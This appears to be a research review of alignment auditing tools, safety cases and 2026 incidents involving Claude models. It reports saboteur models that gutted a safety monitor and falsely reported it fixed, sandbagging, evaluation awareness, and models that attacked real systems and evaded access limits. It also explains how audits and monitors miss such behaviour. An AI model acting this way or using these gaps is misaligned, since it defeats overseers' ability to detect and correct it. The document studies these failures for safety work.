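Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with supervised secrecy training and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. The likely reason is that document training includes descriptions of the flaw, which an auditor may recover by getting the model to continue raw text. Transcript training includes many examples of the behaviour but no description of it.

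Accidental flaws rarely come with such descriptions, so the transcript-trained models are more realistic in that respect, and the tools did worse on them. Sheshadri and colleagues say only that nobody knows which kind of training best matches future models, and they recommend testing tools on several kinds.

Later work on the benchmark has found the same divide. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two ways of comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. The first takes the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix and keeps only the largest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ in the singular value decomposition, on the theory that the planted behaviour is concentrated there. It clearly beat earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. The second exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-word predictions,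 so that words the fine-tuned model would normally suppress appear in its output. It performed about as well as the first and needs no access to the weights.

It is less clear why KTO makes a flaw harder to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes training "student" models on AuditBench models and then questioning the students. The students confessed more than the original models, but students of KTO models confessed far less than the others. The KTO models may have a stronger habit of concealment, which the students pick up before they learn the secret, or they may have less knowledge of their own flaw and so have little to confess. The paper favours the second explanation but acknowledges that both predict the same drop in confessions. The difference matters to an auditor because better questioning could overcome concealment but not a lack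 of knowledge.

How a model organism is made can affect audits. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined clinical models with planted biases. Among models with a gender bias, one interpretability tool revealed less about those that had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). This suggests that damaging chat quality during training leaves extra traces for a tool to find. But among models with a racial bias, the tool revealed more about those that were more accurate at their task, so the effect of model quality was not consistent.

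Some audits may also fail because the model doesn't reliably show its hidden behaviour. AuditBench includes a second set of models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. Only seven of the 13 tested for *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen did. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a limited number of parameters to bring out hidden behaviour, worked on all seven. The main AuditBench results use the Llama models, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than ordinary Llama.

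Researchers implant these behaviours with narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the question of whether a tool that helps find them would also help find behaviours that arose naturally. Even a perfect set of planted flaws would leave this question open.

### Introspection adapters

Marks has since co-authored two tools designed to get the target model to describe its own behaviour in plain language. The first, the introspection adapter of April 2026, is the add-on that reported 16 of the 52 behaviours in the replicated reward-model game.

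To make an introspection adapter, researchers start from a base model and fine-tune many copies, each with a different known behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* describes 682 such copies in eight categories. One plays down fire risks and another mentions tidal pools whatever the topic. The researchers then train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that works with all of the copies. They attach it to a copy, ask a question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and train the adapter so that the copy describes its planted behaviour. Training changes only the adapter, A, to minimise the average of −log p(y | x) for the model M + Δᵢ + A, where M is the base model, Δᵢ is the fine-tuning that planted behaviour i, x is the question and y is the correct description. Since the same question has a different right answer for each copy, a stock reply won't work, and A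 has to draw on whatever Δᵢ put into the model.

A further training stage discourages made-up answers. The adapter answers questions about copies it has not seen, a judge model scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers train the adapter to produce accurate reports rather than inaccurate ones.

On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The scores for these rival tools differ from those in the current version of the benchmark, so the adapter's 59% and the current leading tool's 58.0% aren't directly comparable. The adapter described the planted behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

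The adapter also helped somewhat with the sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues' blue team had failed to identify. With it attached, the two models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. They did not correctly describe when they underperformed. Another test used nine models that had learned from attackers' training data to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Summaries of the adapter's reports identified the loss of safeguards in 57.8% of attempts, but the reports never mentioned the cipher.

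The adapter's main weakness is that it makes false reports. When attached to the plain base model, it often reports behaviours from its own training set that the model doesn't have. AuditBench's scoring is lenient about such errors, since the agent can propose ten candidates and be wrong about nine. The reports also seem to depend partly on which behaviours the adapter's training made it likely to report. Including harmless role-play models in that training cut the rate at which it described AuditBench's more clearly misaligned behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it became less likely to report anything bad.

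A more important limit for developers is that the adapter works best on behaviours a model acquired after the adapter's base version. For two AuditBench behaviours, the rates of correct reports were 22% and 26% when the researchers planted the behaviour afterwards, but 8% and 10% when it was already in the base model. The tool would therefore be less effective for a developer who suspects the base model itself, though even 8% is better than the zero that direct questioning had produced.

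### Natural language autoencoders

The second tool turns a model's activations into text. Nobody knows what an activation really represents, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

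The team makes two copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and outputs an estimate of the activation, ĥ. The team trains the verbaliser by reinforcement learning with the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², which is higher when the estimate is closer, and trains the reconstructor on the same error by ordinary regression. This reward doesn't require readable English, and some runs in early experiments ended up producing garbled text. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, and then penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far. By the end of training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

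The pair could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. They also tested whether editing an explanation would change what the model did. As Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a hungry man and a carrot, the explanation showed it planning to rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

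Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such case, the explanations kept referring to Russian before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing the vodka with champagne made no difference. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

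In another case, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on that. They referred to deception only when Claude gave its answer, so the team concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces influence between features, also showed the model relying on its earlier answer. The explanations also contained signs that Claude suspected it was being tested when it had not said so.

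The team then went back to the original reward-model game, with a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent as the auditor. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that with the tool but no access to the training data, the agent identified the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and found explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias. These results can't be compared with the July 2025 investigator's 13%, which came from a different auditor using different software.

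This is better evidence for white-box auditing than anything in AuditBench, because earlier successes in the game had depended on the training data. But the result depended on the choice of layer. The team read activations from just before the middle of the network, where previous research had already located the concept of reward-model bias. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its explanations mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Auditors of a new model would not know which layer to choose and might have to train the tool several times. The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the target, so it inherits the target's training on the invented documents, and its explanations may partly come from that training rather than from the activations. This would be a bigger problem for a scientist than for an auditor, who wants to uncover the secret by any means.

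The agent did worse with access to all of the training data than with only the part that contained the invented documents, because it assumed that the problem lay in the later stages of training and searched there. When it had only that part, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and the new tool added nothing.

The explanations also contain false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring words. But they could check this only for claims about the text. A false claim about what the model is thinking would be much harder to catch, so they recommend confirming anything important by another method.

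Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to explain, and there is one activation for every token at the chosen layer. Reading every explanation becomes impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Transcripts in real audits often exceed that, so the auditor still has to guess where to look.

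## What a passed audit can add to a safety case

Developers audit a model to help decide what they can safely let it do. They can retrain the model or hold it back if auditors find a serious flaw, but if auditors find nothing, the developers still have to argue that the model is safe. They can do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A passed audit can be part of that evidence, but its value depends on how likely the auditors were to find a flaw if there was one.

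The practice of using audits in safety cases comes from Anthropic's reports and from joint work, some of which Marks co-authored. He does not discuss safety cases in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*.

### Audits in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic first tried out such an argument in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might autonomously take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2025) explained that nothing in its safety policy yet depended on this conclusion, because Claude Opus 4 had not reached the level of ability at which the company expected to need such an argument.

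METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the pilot and sorted the public evidence into seven kinds. These included the alignment audit, tests of the model's abilities, experiments with model organisms, the behaviour of released models and the safeguards around them.

The argument was easier to follow in the early 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's (2026) summary, Anthropic claimed that its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of any, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The last claim matters because finding no evidence of such goals means little if the model could have hidden them. Anthropic also listed alignment audits among its measures for reducing risk, though an audit reduces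 risk only if a bad result would change what the company does.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into smaller claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company doesn't know about. Four lines of evidence support this claim. Anthropic thinks that its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make such misalignment unlikely. It thinks that the particular training it used and its experience with training designed to produce bad models each make it only somewhat unlikely. Further claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and safeguards that would limit the harm if a model turned out to be misaligned.

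Model organisms therefore support the safety case in two ways. Researchers use them to test audits, and the difficulty of making them suggests that misaligned models rarely arise by accident. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* had already made the second argument about coherently or subtly misaligned models. The argument is reasonable but not very strong, because a small team may struggle to instil a goal on purpose that a much longer training run could instil by accident if it rewarded the goal often enough.

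Outside reviewers have so far tested the reasoning more than the audits. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

Sam Bowman, who does the human part of Anthropic's pre-release audits, proposed a related strategy in a 2025 essay, *Putting up Bumpers*. He compared developers to a child whose bowling ball reaches the pins because bumpers keep it out of the gutters. Developers who can't reliably train an aligned model can still build several largely independent ways to catch a misaligned one, then correct the training and try again. An audit is most useful to this plan when it finds a problem, whereas a safety case draws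 on audits that found none. Both approaches need checks that don't all fail for the same reason.

### The saboteur test

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers tested whether the company's own audit would catch a model working against the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which Marks co-authored, describes the test. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. They called the saboteurs overt because they had not trained these models to hide their sabotage.

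All five models started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. To make a saboteur, the team instructed this version to sabotage the company's work and had it plan in a scratchpad before responding. They then removed the instructions and the plan from the transcript and trained the model on the rest, so that it learned to sabotage without instructions. They trained two of the three saboteurs on examples of subtle sabotage, and the third on examples of sabotage meant to do as much damage as possible. They also trained one of the subtle saboteurs on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing serious safety violations.

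The team next ran the automated part of the company's usual audit, an internal version of Petri, with the same settings as for a real release. It used about 700 seed instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman had two hours to examine the results and decide which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

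The transcripts contained some blatant examples. In one scenario, engineers asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur rewrote the functions that look for deception and self-preservation so that they returned nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed. In another scenario, an employee ordered a saboteur to release an AI model without authorisation. The saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic and that the order might be a test, then refused.

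Without Bowman, the auditing agent found only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. It had scored most of the incriminating transcripts correctly, but it lost the evidence when it combined them into an average score and a written summary. The benign models also misbehaved more than a released Claude model, in scattered and erratic ways, so a few cases of clear sabotage did not stand out.

If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08, too close to 2 for anyone to notice. Someone who sorts the transcripts from highest to lowest score sees those 20 first. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had rated as bizarre.

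Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded on its own if they had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. But an auditor who relied on averages could still have missed a saboteur that behaved as well as a released model most of the time.

The test was easier than a real audit in several ways. Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage, so he did not have to come up with the hypothesis. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. Some of their confessions came from prefilling or their scratchpads, and those techniques may work only on models trained this way. The confessions obtained with those techniques probably did not decide the result, because Bowman also found overt acts of sabotage by all three.

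More importantly, the test covers only sabotage that the model makes no effort to conceal. A model that hid its sabotage could do slightly worse work than it is capable of and make every failure look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks to catch this, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do effectively.

### Two illustrative calculations

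The audit caught every saboteur in the test, but there were only three. If an audit catches a fraction r of such models, and each catch is independent, it catches all three with probability r³. This probability is 5% when r is about 0.37, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate is only about 37%. To raise the bound to 90%, the team would need to catch 29 saboteurs out of 29. The agent alone caught one of the three, which gives a lower bound below 2%.

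These figures are only illustrative. Bowman found explicit evidence against every saboteur, so the true detection rate for models like these is probably well above 37%. But the calculation treats the three saboteurs as a random sample of the models that developers worry about, even though one team made all three from the same base model.

A passed audit adds more to a safety case when the audit detects a larger share of flawed models. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw before the audit, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. If the audit detects 90% of the flawed models, the other 10 pass along with the 900 sound ones, so a model that passes has a 10 in 910 chance of being flawed, or about 1%. If the audit detects only 22%, 78 flawed models pass, and the chance rises to 78 in 978, or about 8%.

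If p is the chance of a flaw before the audit and r is the recall, the chance after a clean audit is p(1 − r)/(1 − pr). When p is small, this is roughly p(1 − r), so a clean audit with 90% recall removes about nine tenths of the risk. One with 22% recall, close to the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest group of models, removes about a fifth. With 37% recall, the bound from the saboteur test, a 10% chance of a flaw falls to about 6.5%.

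The 10% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Anthropic's arguments about earlier models and its training process are in effect arguments for a lower starting figure. If those arguments are right, the model was probably safe before the audit, but an audit with low recall does little to make up for any mistake in them.

Recall also varies by flaw. A clean audit greatly reduces the chance that a model is an overt saboteur, but hardly changes the chance that it is quietly doing slightly worse work. The remaining risk is therefore concentrated in the flaws that auditors are worst at finding. A safety case that gives a single figure for its audit's reliability would hide this.

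### Flaws that nobody planted

A developer needs to know an audit's recall for flaws that arise by accident, but recall has been measured on flaws that researchers planted. Marks wrote in 2025 that it would eventually be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress in auditing came from model organisms. He saw a huge risk that the field would then develop techniques that work only on model organisms, or that work much less well on real models.

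Marks proposed testing auditing agents on models that companies have already released, and scoring them against the problems people have since discovered. An agent could look for Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on tasks, or for the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. He acknowledged that researchers would still not know whether an agent had found every problem. They would also need an agent whose training data did not mention the problem, since otherwise it might already have the answer.

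Four incidents in 2026 provided an unplanned test of this kind. A configuration error had left Claude models connected to the internet during cybersecurity exercises, and they attacked real systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

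In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditing had never included a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and no intended solution within the exercise's scope.

The audits had caught some behaviour of this kind. Anthropic had already seen Claude Mythos Preview search recklessly for users' credentials, and had seen Claude Fable 5 make excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. It had not foreseen how far a model would go. Auditing games have trouble measuring this because they score auditors on whether they identify a flaw. An auditor who reported that a model was sometimes reckless would win the game, but a developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how much damage the recklessness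 could do.

A flaw can also be common in one setting and hard to see in others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. An audit might miss such behaviour, even with thousands of transcripts, if it never reproduced those conditions.

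Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases from October. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Researchers could use any of these cases to score an auditor in the way Marks suggested.

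However, a list of problems found after release is also incomplete. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident. The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. An auditor scored against the first list would have received no credit for finding the behaviour in the fourth incident.

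Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours. By November, the automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 included a test for publishing harmful content to public package registries, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This should help catch a repeat, but it makes the incident less useful for measuring recall, because the audit now includes instructions to look for that behaviour.

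The incidents also affected Anthropic's overall rating of alignment risk, which rose from very low to low in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for Mythos 5.2. But he called marginal ratings of this kind "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then judges without a clear rule. He added that the decisions are usually good.

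### Models that hide, and models that recognise a test

Greenblatt doubts that today's models can stand in for the systems that worry him most, because they are too bad at keeping secrets. This doubt applies to safety cases as well. He thinks there is a decent chance that very powerful AI systems will also be bad at keeping secrets, but those systems would be much easier to audit, so he sees less value in preparing for them. By this reasoning, a high win rate is reassuring mainly about systems that keep secrets badly, which need auditing least.

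Another commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* went further. Even if an audit found every planted flaw, they would hesitate to conclude that a new model which passed was aligned, because a model working against its auditors would exploit whatever the auditors had overlooked. The calculation above assumes that the measured recall applies to the new model, which is false if that model can choose where to hide its flaws.

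Anthropic has answered that its models are not yet good enough at deception. It said this about Opus 4.6, and in April 2026 it said that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to deceive did not invalidate the evidence. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens as models improve, and the company would need to establish it again for each model. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, a paper from February 2026, found that strategic deception can already mislead audits.

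A model that can recognise when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, can mislead an audit without an elaborate plan. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. An auditor who read only its reasoning would have missed those suspicions. They make good behaviour in those transcripts weaker evidence, though they do not prove that the model behaved differently. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

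In October 2025, Marks co-authored work on a possible remedy, which changes a model's internal activations during a test so that it acts as it would in real use. White-box tools could then be useful even where they don't reveal a flaw themselves, by making the results of ordinary behavioural tests more believable.

During the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for their behaviour in the real world.

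Mythos 5 may not simply have been mistaken about where it was. Researchers reran it from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make the environment look more real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic said the model seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic considered the model's reasoning biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue, and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

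Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's same argument that nothing was real. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour, and the cybersecurity classifiers from Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Adding checks to a safety case therefore helps less if they all rely on what the model writes about itself.
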